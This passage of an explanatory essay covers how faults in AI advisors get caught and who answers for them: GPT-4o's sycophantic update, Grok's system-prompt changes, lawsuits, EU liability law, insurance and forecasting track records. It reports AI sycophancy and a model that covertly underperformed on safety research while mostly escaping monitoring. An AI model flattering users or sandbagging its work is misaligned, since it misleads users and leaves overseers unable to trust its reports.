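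Error correction caught this fault, helped by OpenAI's concern for its reputation. Second opinions and accountability played little part, although some families later sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o. It also helped that absurd praise is easy to recognise in a single conversation, and that regular users could compare the new version with the one they had used the week before. OpenAI had expected the effect to be subtle and had not actively announced the update, so users had to work out for themselves that something had changed.

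A milder version of the same fault might have remained. Users who tried the update before its release had preferred it, so the usual signal of customer satisfaction was misleading. OpenAI wrote that "so many people" were "depending on a single system for guidance", and that it had not made personal advice a main focus of its safety work.

The market does not seem to have made AI flattery worse. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend toward more sycophancy in newer ones. Their participants also found a deliberately sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Competition may therefore discourage extreme flattery without reducing the usual amount.

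### The changes to Grok in 2025

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers many questions in public on Musk's social network, X. In 2025 xAI or its staff changed Grok's political answers several times, mostly by rewriting its system prompt.

In February, users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. On 14 May, Grok started inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects such as baseball. The company again blamed an unauthorised change. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and began publishing its system prompts.

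In July, after Musk complained that Grok repeated the views of the established media, xAI instructed it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The company deleted posts and removed the instruction. On 12 July it apologized and said that a faulty update, active for 16 hours, had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users.

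The public caught these faults because Grok's answers were public and were bizarre or offensive enough for anyone to see that something was wrong. Publishing the prompts also helped, because outsiders could see the new July instruction and connect it with the change in Grok's answers.

The New York Times put 41 political questions from a University of Chicago survey to successive versions of Grok. It reported in September 2025 that by 11 July, updates to Grok had moved its answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly about social issues. Someone who asked Grok a single question would have had no way to notice either shift.

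Musk had openly asked for changes that would move Grok to the right, so no one at xAI had to treat the rightward shift as a fault. In July a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and it answered misinformation. Musk called the reply idiotic and promised to fix it by the morning. The next day's version named low birth rates. People disagree about which answer is better, but xAI had changed overnight what all of Grok's users would hear. Forethought warns that if people come to understand the world mainly through AI, influencing many AI systems at once could be much easier than influencing many people or organisations.

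Rival chatbots limited the damage, because Grok had only a few per cent of chatbot visits and anyone who suspected a slant could put the same question to a model that Musk did not control. Having several sources protects people better against a bias that one owner adds on purpose than against mistakes that all providers' models learned from the same text.

Neither company seems to have lost many customers. In Momentic's figures, ChatGPT still had 78% to 79% of visits through August 2025, four months after the sycophantic update. Grok's share was 2.6% in May 2025, 2.4% in October and 3.5% the following January. These figures don't show how much either company would have grown without the scandal. Less than a week after the Hitler posts, the US Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million, alongside similar contracts with three of its rivals. If reputation disciplined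 the companies, it did so mainly through their fear of losing business rather than through actual losses.

### Repairing every copy at once

OpenAI took less than a week to correct the advice of a model with hundreds of millions of users. Correcting medical advice on stomach ulcers took about twelve years, and even then individual doctors had to read the new recommendation and change their habits.

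A provider can also find faults that no single user could see. Using software to classify conversations, Anthropic found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships. People disputed Claude's answers more often when discussing relationships, and Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where people disputed its answers, compared with 9% where they didn't. Anthropic's researchers wrote artificial scenarios that imitated this pressure and used them to train the next models.

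Anthropic then gave the new models the beginnings of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic changed much else between the two models, so it cannot say how much of the gain came from the new training. Another Claude model graded the responses and may have missed faults it shares with the models it graded. The researchers saw only what Claude wrote, not whether anyone's relationship got better or worse afterwards.

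People can fix a fault in an AI model faster than they can change a human profession's advice, but this doesn't shorten the time needed to find the fault. Suppose a profession gives bad advice to a million people a year and takes twelve years to stop, so 12 million people receive it. A model that gives the same advice to 10 million people a year will reach about 190,000 if someone finds and fixes the fault within a week, but 20 million if nobody notices for two years, even if the repair then takes only an hour.

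Some faults have been much harder to spot than flattery or praise for Hitler. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. The company's monitoring mostly missed this, even though the work's recipients were specialists.

Central repair also has limits. A provider cannot recall a model that people have downloaded to their own computers, and restoring an old version does not help someone who has already quit a job on bad advice. The provider also decides what counts as a fault. OpenAI used its control over its model to remove flattery within days, and xAI used the same kind of control to change Grok's politics.

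### The effect on human sources

If different AI models make the same mistakes, people need other sources to discover those mistakes. Many of those sources are websites where people answer one another's questions, write encyclopaedia articles or report the news. AI advisors acquired much of their information by training on these sites and now compete with them for readers.

The clearest losses are at Stack Overflow, where programmers ask and answer technical questions. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared its activity with that of similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and of mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was then less useful. Within six months of ChatGPT's release, activity at Stack Overflow had fallen by about 25% relative to these sites. Experienced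 and inexperienced users cut back by similar amounts, and other users' ratings of the remaining posts did not change noticeably, which suggests that the decline was not limited to trivial questions.

The number of questions users post each month has continued to fall, from more than 100,000 in November 2022 to fewer than 4,000 in December 2025. AI is unlikely to be the only reason, since the number was already falling before ChatGPT appeared and many users disliked the site's strict moderation.

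Wikipedia has held up better. Reeves, Yin and Simperl (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement*, studied twelve language editions and found no fall in readers, page views, editors or edits after ChatGPT's release. Page views grew less in languages spoken where ChatGPT was available, which may mean that ChatGPT slowed their growth. A decline may have come later. In October 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported that page views by people had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. It attributed the fall to AI answers and social media, but this comparison was not a controlled study.

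News publishers and other websites lose visitors when a search engine answers the question itself. In 2025, Pew Research Center published an analysis of almost 69,000 Google searches by 900 American adults. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to pages with an AI summary and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a source inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Google disputed the method, and part of the gap may exist because AI summaries tend to appear for simple questions, which need no further reading. But visits from Google search to more than 2,500 news sites also fell by a third in the year to November 2025, according to figures cited by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism.

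#### Why a decline would weaken error correction

A wrong answer on Stack Overflow is public, so a programmer who tries it and fails can vote it down, explain the problem or post a better answer. This helps later visitors and any AI model trained on the page. If a chatbot gives the programmer the same wrong answer, the correction will probably stay in a private conversation. The next person to ask might get the same answer, with no public objection beside it.

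Providers can learn from those conversations, which far outnumber the questions ever asked on Stack Overflow. But other providers and the public cannot inspect them, and OpenAI's experience with thumbs-up ratings shows that users' approval can be a poor measure of whether advice is good.

Human sources can also remain available but stop being independent of AI. In *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia*, Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff (2024) set detection software to flag only 1% of articles written before ChatGPT. It flagged more than 5% of new English articles collected in August 2024. A reader who checks a chatbot's answer against such an article may be comparing two outputs of the same model. Forethought adds that later models train on what today's models write, so an early mistake can last.

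#### Evidence against the fear

Communities that offer more than answers may lose less activity to AI. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found that visits and questions at Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release, but activity in Reddit's programming communities did not. They think social ties kept people there. Since August 2025, Wikipedia has let its administrators skip the usual week of discussion when deleting articles that show clear signs of unreviewed AI writing. Spiro found no measurable sign that human forecasters adopted AI models' errors in the first months after ChatGPT's release.

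Models do not necessarily get worse when some of their training text comes from other models. In a 2024 experiment, Shumailov and colleagues trained each generation of a small language model on the previous generation's output, and the quality steadily fell. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved for a simple statistical model that the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if each one learns only from the last. But if developers keep all the earlier data and add to it, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times (π²/6) its original level. The team's experiments with language models showed the same pattern.

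Keeping old text preserves what people have already written, but it cannot answer questions about next year's software or replace reporting from a town whose newspaper has closed. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for new writing, and some do. In 2024 OpenAI signed agreements with Stack Overflow and with News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*. Such payments can keep a newsroom open, but paying Stack Overflow's owner does not give unpaid volunteers a reason to answer questions on a site where few people still ask them.

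## What courts, laws and insurers do when AI advice causes harm

OpenAI and xAI withdrew their faulty updates in 2025 without a court order. This protected later users but did not help anyone who had already acted on bad advice. Premise 5 of the argument is that such people can seldom hold anyone accountable for the harm. Courts in Canada, Germany, China and the United States have now heard cases relevant to that premise.

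### What a client can do about a negligent doctor or lawyer

To win a negligence claim against a surgeon, a patient must show that the surgeon owed them a duty of care, did worse than a competent surgeon would have, and injured them as a result. The duty is rarely in dispute, because it begins when the surgeon takes on the patient. The patient can also complain to the licensing board, which can stop the surgeon from practising even if nobody sues.

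Insurance makes it more likely that a successful claimant gets paid. English solicitors must carry at least £2 million of cover for each claim, so a client may recover money even if the solicitor has gone bankrupt. Most American states do not require lawyers to have insurance. Professionals also find it hard to use contracts to avoid liability. In 1963 the Supreme Court of California refused to enforce a waiver of the right to sue that a hospital had required a patient to sign before admission.

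| Protection | Doctor or lawyer | Provider of an AI advisor |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care to the client | Well established | In dispute |
| Standard for judging the advice | What a competent member of the profession would have done | None agreed |
| A licence that someone can withdraw | Yes | No |
| A disciplinary body | Yes | No, although state attorneys general and consumer regulators can sue |
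| Compulsory insurance | In some places | No |
| Limits on liability in the contract | Often unenforceable | Common, but courts have rarely tested them |

Many places forbid practising medicine or law without a licence, so AI providers can also face claims of unlicensed practice, which licensed doctors and lawyers do not. Even if providers were as liable for bad advice as these professionals are, that might do more to compensate people than to improve the advice, since most studies of malpractice law have found little or no effect on the quality of care.

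### Businesses that put a chatbot on their own website

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days, but it linked to a page with the airline's real policy, which did not allow refunds after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

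The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat every AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. A company would then be liable for a chatbot's false summary just as it would be for an employee's.

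A German court has since reached a similar result. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a case against a company run by two doctors. The company's website chatbot falsely told visitors that the two were specialists in aesthetic medicine or surgery. The Higher Regional Court of Hamm held the doctors responsible regardless of what data the chatbot had learned from, and ordered an end to the false claims. It allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court because the question was new.

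DLA Piper found no similar American decision by June 2026. However, a 2025 California law, AB 316, bars companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in a civil case that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law addresses only part of the responsibility gap, because a company can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something or someone else caused it.

These decisions may not help someone who asks a general AI advisor about back surgery. An airline knows its own refund policy and can easily check what its chatbot tells people about it, but OpenAI doesn't know the condition of a user's back. OpenAI was also not a party to either case.

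### The Character.AI ruling and settlement

Character.AI, made by Character Technologies, lets people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters. In February 2024, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died by suicide after long conversations with one of them. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google. The chatbot was more a companion than an advisor, but the case raised the question whether a provider is liable for what its model tells a user.

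On 21 May 2025, a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She ruled that Garcia could pursue claims that the app was a defective product, that the defendants owed a duty of care, and that Google was liable as the maker of a component (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*). At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow a claim. Nobody had yet proved that the chatbot contributed to the death.

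No jury decided that question, because in January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle with Garcia and several other families on unpublished terms. A settlement compensates a family sooner and spares them a trial. But it creates no precedent for the next claimant, and it may keep evidence about the model's faults out of public view.

### The cases against OpenAI over deaths and psychological harm

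In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve cases against OpenAI from across California so that one judge could manage them. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026) also paused all twelve until that judge was in place. The plaintiffs are users and the families or estates of people who died. They allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions or suicidal thoughts, and that OpenAI released it without reasonable safety testing. The design faults they list include a memory for intimate details and a heightened tendency to agree with users.

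The group that asked for coordination argued that their cases involved the same defendants and the same version of ChatGPT. OpenAI supported the request, but the plaintiffs in two of the twelve cases opposed it. Sharing a model is an advantage to the plaintiffs because a single set of internal documents about it could help all twelve. Twelve patients suing twelve different surgeons would each need separate evidence of carelessness.

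Each plaintiff must still prove that ChatGPT caused the harm in their case. In the lawsuit over the death of 16-year-old Adam Raine, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide*, 2025). The company also said he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began years before he used it. A jury would have to decide whether he would have died without the conversations, which cannot be determined by testing the model.

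In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause a separate suit over a chatbot's alleged role in two deaths, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). The ruling decided only that the state cases would not settle everything in the federal one. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone.

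### Suits over legal, business and medical advice

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, in a federal court in Illinois, involves something closer to ordinary professional advice. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer to reopen it, and he told her she had signed away the right to do so. She uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and the answer was yes. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 court filings, one of which cited a case that did not exist.

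In this case the insurer that had to respond to the filings, Nippon Life, is seeking compensation, rather than the user who received the advice. The law has usually given people few rights to sue an opponent's lawyer over bad advice, so Nippon Life instead accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence.

OpenAI replied that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice and cannot have the knowledge or intent these claims require. Nippon Life answered that OpenAI is responsible for its own tool and formed the necessary intent in the way it trained the model. The court had not decided whether to dismiss the case when Kalish wrote in October 2026. He notes that Illinois has a 1917 law against corporations practising law, which seems to fit better than Nippon Life's choice, an older law written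 for unlicensed individuals.

The problem extends beyond one claimant. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Some of those people may have had good claims that they could not have brought without AI.

In July 2026 the owner of a bridal design business sued OpenAI over confidentiality agreements that ChatGPT had drafted for her to send to manufacturers. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (2026), she says the agreements protected her much less than ChatGPT had led her to believe. She also asked ChatGPT to sign contracts promising to tell the truth, and it gave what it called a binding electronic signature. She now wants the court to enforce that promise against OpenAI.

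Two men have brought claims over medical advice from ChatGPT. David Rosenthal says it helped him choose medications, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor, according to CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis*. He later went into hospital with mental health problems. A Florida pastor alleges that bad advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*.

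States can also sue, which matters when the harm to each user is too small or too hard to prove. The Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Shapiro Administration Sues Character.AI* describes a chatbot that claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and gave a fake licence number. Pennsylvania wants a court to order the company to stop such claims, and the state does not need to find an injured patient first.

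### Whether any court has held a provider liable

By October 2026, no court in these cases had ordered a model's provider to pay for harmful advice, and one Chinese court had cleared a provider. A man named Liang had used an AI system to research a university. Its answers included a campus that did not exist and, later, a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) for the mistake. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed his claim in the winter of 2025–26, and neither side appealed, according to the news site Sixth Tone.

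| Case | Defendant | Latest position |
|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Business using a chatbot | Business lost in 2024 |
| Hamm court, doctors' website | Business using a chatbot | Business lost, with an appeal allowed |
| Hangzhou court, invented campus | Provider | Provider won |
| *Garcia v. Character Technologies* | Provider, its founders and Google | Most claims survived, then the parties settled |
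| Twelve California cases | OpenAI | Coordinated in February 2026, with liability undecided |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI* | OpenAI | Motion to dismiss undecided in October 2026 |
| Suits over business and medical advice | OpenAI | Filed in 2026 and undecided |

This record partly supports premise 5. Injured people can identify the providers, sue them and sometimes obtain a settlement, so it is too strong to say that nobody is accountable. But the claims that have got furthest involve deaths and a lot of public attention. A person who loses a few thousand dollars by following bad tax advice would probably spend more on a lawyer than they could recover.

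The absence of judgments against providers is weak evidence about how these cases will end. Most of the cases are less than two years old, and it took about a decade for the credit rating agencies to pay out over the ratings they gave before 2008.

### Whether a chatbot is a product or a service

If a chatbot legally counts as a product, strict liability may let an injured user win by proving that it was defective and caused the injury, without proving that the provider was careless. If it counts as a service, the user usually has to prove negligence, which is difficult when the evidence is on the provider's computers.

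In *Garcia*, the judge treated the app as a product because the claims were about particular design features. OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in the California cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The Hangzhou court classified AI answers as a service, so Liang had to prove both fault and harm.

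Older cases about printed advice show why the distinction matters. In 1991 an American appeals court ruled that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopaedia was not liable to two readers who had relied on it, eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court held that product liability law covers the physical book and not the ideas in it. But American courts have treated inaccurate flight charts as defective products, and the judges in the mushroom case explained that a chart is more like a compass than a book.

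An AI advisor explains ideas, as the encyclopaedia did, but it also gives a particular user instructions to act on, as a chart does for a pilot. Plaintiffs therefore have a stronger case when they complain about how a model behaves in general than when they complain about one wrong answer. Excessive agreement with users, for example, is a design fault that a provider can measure and reduce, whereas a single answer that gives the wrong dose looks more like an error in a book.

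This strategy has worked against social media companies. In March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and ordered $375 million in penalties. The next day a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing and running their platforms and awarded $6 million. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* argues that Nippon Life could use the same approach by treating ChatGPT's failure to refuse as a design fault. On this view, OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to stop where legal information becomes legal advice. Such a rule would protect people like Dela Torre from bad advice but also deny good advice to people who cannot afford a lawyer.

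In many American states, a plaintiff who alleges a design defect must also show that a safer design was feasible. This may be difficult because nobody can fully explain why a model gives a particular answer. Plaintiffs who complain of a model's flattery may find this easier. In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o and went back to a version that flattered users less, which suggests that a safer design was available.

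### Whether AI advice is protected speech

Character.AI argued that the First Amendment gives its users a right to receive what its chatbots write. Judge Conway allowed the company to rely on its users' rights but was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output of the large language model (LLM) behind the chatbot was speech. Futurism quotes her as saying that the defendants had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". No higher court has ruled on the point, and none will in that case because the parties settled.

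If AI advice turns out to be protected speech, providers would have a defence much like the one that helped the credit rating agencies. That defence failed in 2009 for ratings that an agency had given only to selected investors. An AI answer to one person's question is more like those private ratings than a newspaper editorial. A doctor who tells a patient to take a dangerous dose cannot defeat a malpractice claim by calling the advice an opinion.

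American providers may also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from liability for content that someone else provided. This defence fits an AI advisor less well than a social network that hosts users' posts, because the model writes the answer itself, although it learned from other people's writing.

### How far a warning shifts the risk to the user

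Almost every provider warns users that its models make mistakes, and many also limit their liability by contract. OpenAI's US terms of December 2024 capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year.

General warnings have helped providers in court. The lawyers Song and Wang report that the Hangzhou court counted the developer's warnings as part of its reasonable care, along with its use of common methods to improve accuracy. In 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in a defamation suit by the radio host Mark Walters, after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge ruled this way partly because of ChatGPT's warnings and partly because the journalist had not believed the answer. Someone suing over harmful medical advice they had believed, rather than over defamation, might have a stronger case.

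Air Canada lost even though its chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The difference may be what a reasonable person would believe. Customers expect an airline to know its own fares, while users have heard many warnings that chatbots invent things. But providers also advertise their models as capable assistants, and the bridal designer says she relied on ChatGPT because of that advertising. Law professor Robin Feldman told the Daily Journal that she expects courts to ask whether such warnings existed and were sufficient.

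If one general warning were always enough to avoid liability, providers would almost never be held accountable, because they could add it to every answer at no cost. A specific warning is more useful. Telling users that a model often gets drug interactions wrong gives them a reason to call a pharmacist, while a notice that appears on every answer does little to help them decide which ones to check.

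### What a claim is worth if the provider cannot pay

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Law360 reported in *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* that the company had debts of more than $50 million. Disney made an opening bid of $20 million for a licence to use some of the company's intellectual property.

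Lawsuits were probably not the main cause of Character.AI's bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the chief executive's court declaration, reports that income from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, while computing alone cost about $7 million a month between January and August 2026. The company would have lost money even without any claims against it, so its failure is poor evidence that liability punishes careless providers.

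The bankruptcy does show what can happen to a claimant who wins too late. Suppose a bankrupt provider has $30 million left after paying its secured lenders and the costs of the case, and it owes ordinary creditors $50 million. Each creditor receives 60 cents on the dollar. If injured users then win another $100 million in damages, they and the other creditors each receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family awarded $5 million gets $1 million.

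A buyer may take over the business without taking over these debts. The *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) says that Character.AI wanted to sell its assets free of all claims, as far as bankruptcy law allows. The auction was due on 1 December 2026, and the court hearing on the sale on 3 and 4 December. Such a sale could let the app keep its name and users while people with old claims divide the proceeds. This resembles the phoenix companies that worry critics of AI agents, except that a judge supervises the sale and creditors can object.

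Claimants have a better chance of collecting damages when they can also sue a richer defendant. Garcia's claims against Google mattered because Google could pay damages that would ruin Character.AI. OpenAI and Google's own AI businesses also have far more money behind them than Character.AI did. The risk of going unpaid is greatest with small companies that build an app on someone else's model, since the app company may have little money and the model's provider may deny responsibility.

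### The European Union's new rules

The European Union has settled by law some questions that American courts are still considering. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law, is due to apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers software, including AI systems that people use over the internet, and treats their providers as manufacturers. An injured person does not have to prove negligence.

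The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the injury, the court can presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely. A provider cannot use its contract to exclude this liability. If the provider is insolvent, a country may choose to compensate victims through a public scheme.

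One important limit for advice is that the directive does not treat information itself as a product, as its introductory text explains. The European Court of Justice took the same view of the earlier law in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product.

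Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is information, like the horseradish column, or the result of defective software. Treating it as a software defect seems more natural when a model regularly gives dangerous answers, because the fault is then in the system that produces them. A single wrong answer from a model that is usually right will be harder to classify.

The directive also leaves out purely financial loss. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Someone who needs an operation after following bad advice may have a claim, but not someone who loses a pension. Only individuals can claim, so a company in Nippon Life's position could not use the directive either.

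A second law, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with some of these cases by making it easier to prove fault in claims under national law, including claims for financial loss in countries that allow them. The European Commission proposed it in 2022, announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and formally did so that October. People with purely financial losses must now rely on each country's ordinary rules on contracts and negligence, which often require them to show exactly what the provider did wrong.

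### Why insurers are excluding AI

Insurance could pay claims that AI providers cannot, but some insurers are trying to avoid the risk. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from certain policies. AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions at that time. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026.

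Insurers find AI models' behaviour hard to predict and have few past claims to base prices on. They also worry that a single fault could harm many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, and each has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year, and the total would exceed $135 million less than once in a thousand years. Charging each business $12,000 brings in $120 million, which is enough to cover the claims with modest reserves.

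Now suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a fault that leads to a claim against every one of them. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But in most years the insurer pays nothing, and in the year of the fault it owes $10 billion, which is more than 80 years of premiums. Few insurers could survive that, even if they had calculated the average correctly.

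The same mathematics applied to mortgage pools before 2008, where the top slice was safe only if borrowers did not default together. Insurers deal with earthquakes by covering many regions, because an earthquake in Chile does not damage houses in Japan. Spreading cover across customers of different AI providers should help similarly, but less if the providers' models make the same mistakes. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not an AI failure that caused thousands of losses at once.

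Insurers also exclude new risks from ordinary policies to sell separate cover for them at a higher price, as they did with cyberattacks, so the AI exclusions do not prove that large losses are coming. In 2025, for example, underwriters at Lloyd's of London began selling cover for losses that a business suffers when its chatbot performs worse than it did when the insurer's partner assessed it. Policies like this usually limit the total payout, so they offer the least protection against the failures that would harm the most people. Governments have responded to the same difficulty with nuclear accidents and terrorism by sharing or limiting the largest losses.

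Exclusions could also affect people who consult human professionals. If a doctor's or accountant's policy excludes claims that involve AI, the insurer might not pay a client harmed by advice the professional took from a model. Insurers would then collect fewer records of how such advice goes wrong. In the 1980s, anaesthetists used insurers' files to find mistakes made across their profession, and researchers would need similar files to do the same for AI advice.

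## Trials of track records, audits and registries for AI advisors

While courts and insurers work out who should pay for bad AI advice, others have tried several ways to check AI systems. Forecasting organisations publish how accurate models are, an outside group has investigated an incident at OpenAI, and a public registry lets anyone rate an AI agent.

### How to score a forecast

Goldman thought a track record might be the best evidence of expertise, but clients rarely have one for a human advisor. Forecasts are the easiest kind of advice to score, because people can eventually see what happened. A common measure is the Brier score, which is

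(probability given − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose an AI advisor tells a patient there is an 80% chance that their back pain will ease within six weeks without surgery. If the pain eases, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. If it does not, the score is 0.8², or 0.64.

Exaggerating and hedging both make an advisor's expected score worse. If the true chance is 80%, an honest forecast scores 0.16 on average (0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64), while claiming certainty scores 0.20 and always hedging at 50% scores 0.25.

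A forecaster can score well because the questions were easy. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* gives the example of predicting that the sun will rise, where even a perfect record is unimpressive. If only one event in ten happens, someone who answers "10%" every time without reading the questions will score 0.09. Comparing forecasters on the same questions is therefore more informative than looking at one forecaster's score alone.

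### Professional forecasters against AI systems

Metaculus, the forecasting website, has compared AI forecasting programs, or bots, with professional forecasters since 2024. In spring 2026, 173 bots answered 297 questions, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter. Ten professionals answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. It then compared the professionals' combined forecast with the combined forecast of the ten bots that had done best on the other questions.

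Each team's points in these comparisons come from the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point lead is roughly the difference between giving the true outcome a 70% probability and a 57% probability. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the results so far.

| Season | Professionals' average lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
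| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The summer lead of 0.26 points is like the difference between 70% and 69.8%. If the two teams were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large about 94% of the time. This does not prove they are equal, because the sample is small. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from a lead of 2.4 points for the bots to a lead of 4.9 for the professionals. The best individuals are still human. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

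The tournament bots differ from the chatbots that most people consult. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring tournament, searches the news through several services and combines repeated forecasts. Metaculus also entered 65 simpler bots, which gave different models the same instructions, and none reached the top ten. A patient therefore cannot assume that a chatbot is as reliable as a winning bot, even if both run the same model.

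ForecastBench, a separate test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate. In October 2025, the superforecasters were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.081 compared with 0.101 for GPT-4.5, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. But the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, and used statistical methods to estimate how they would compare on later questions. Good Judgment objects in *Not So Fast* that this compares improving AI systems with an old snapshot of people who worked largely alone. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the result, but the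 institute also acknowledges that its estimate becomes less reliable over time.

Some of the accuracy on ForecastBench may come from copying market prices. Many of its questions are taken from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. *The copier line* calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. A program that repeated the price would therefore have had a better record than most of them. Copying a good source can be sensible, but it adds no new information, and the copier's record would stop being a useful guide if people stopped betting.

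### Testing one model on thousands of questions

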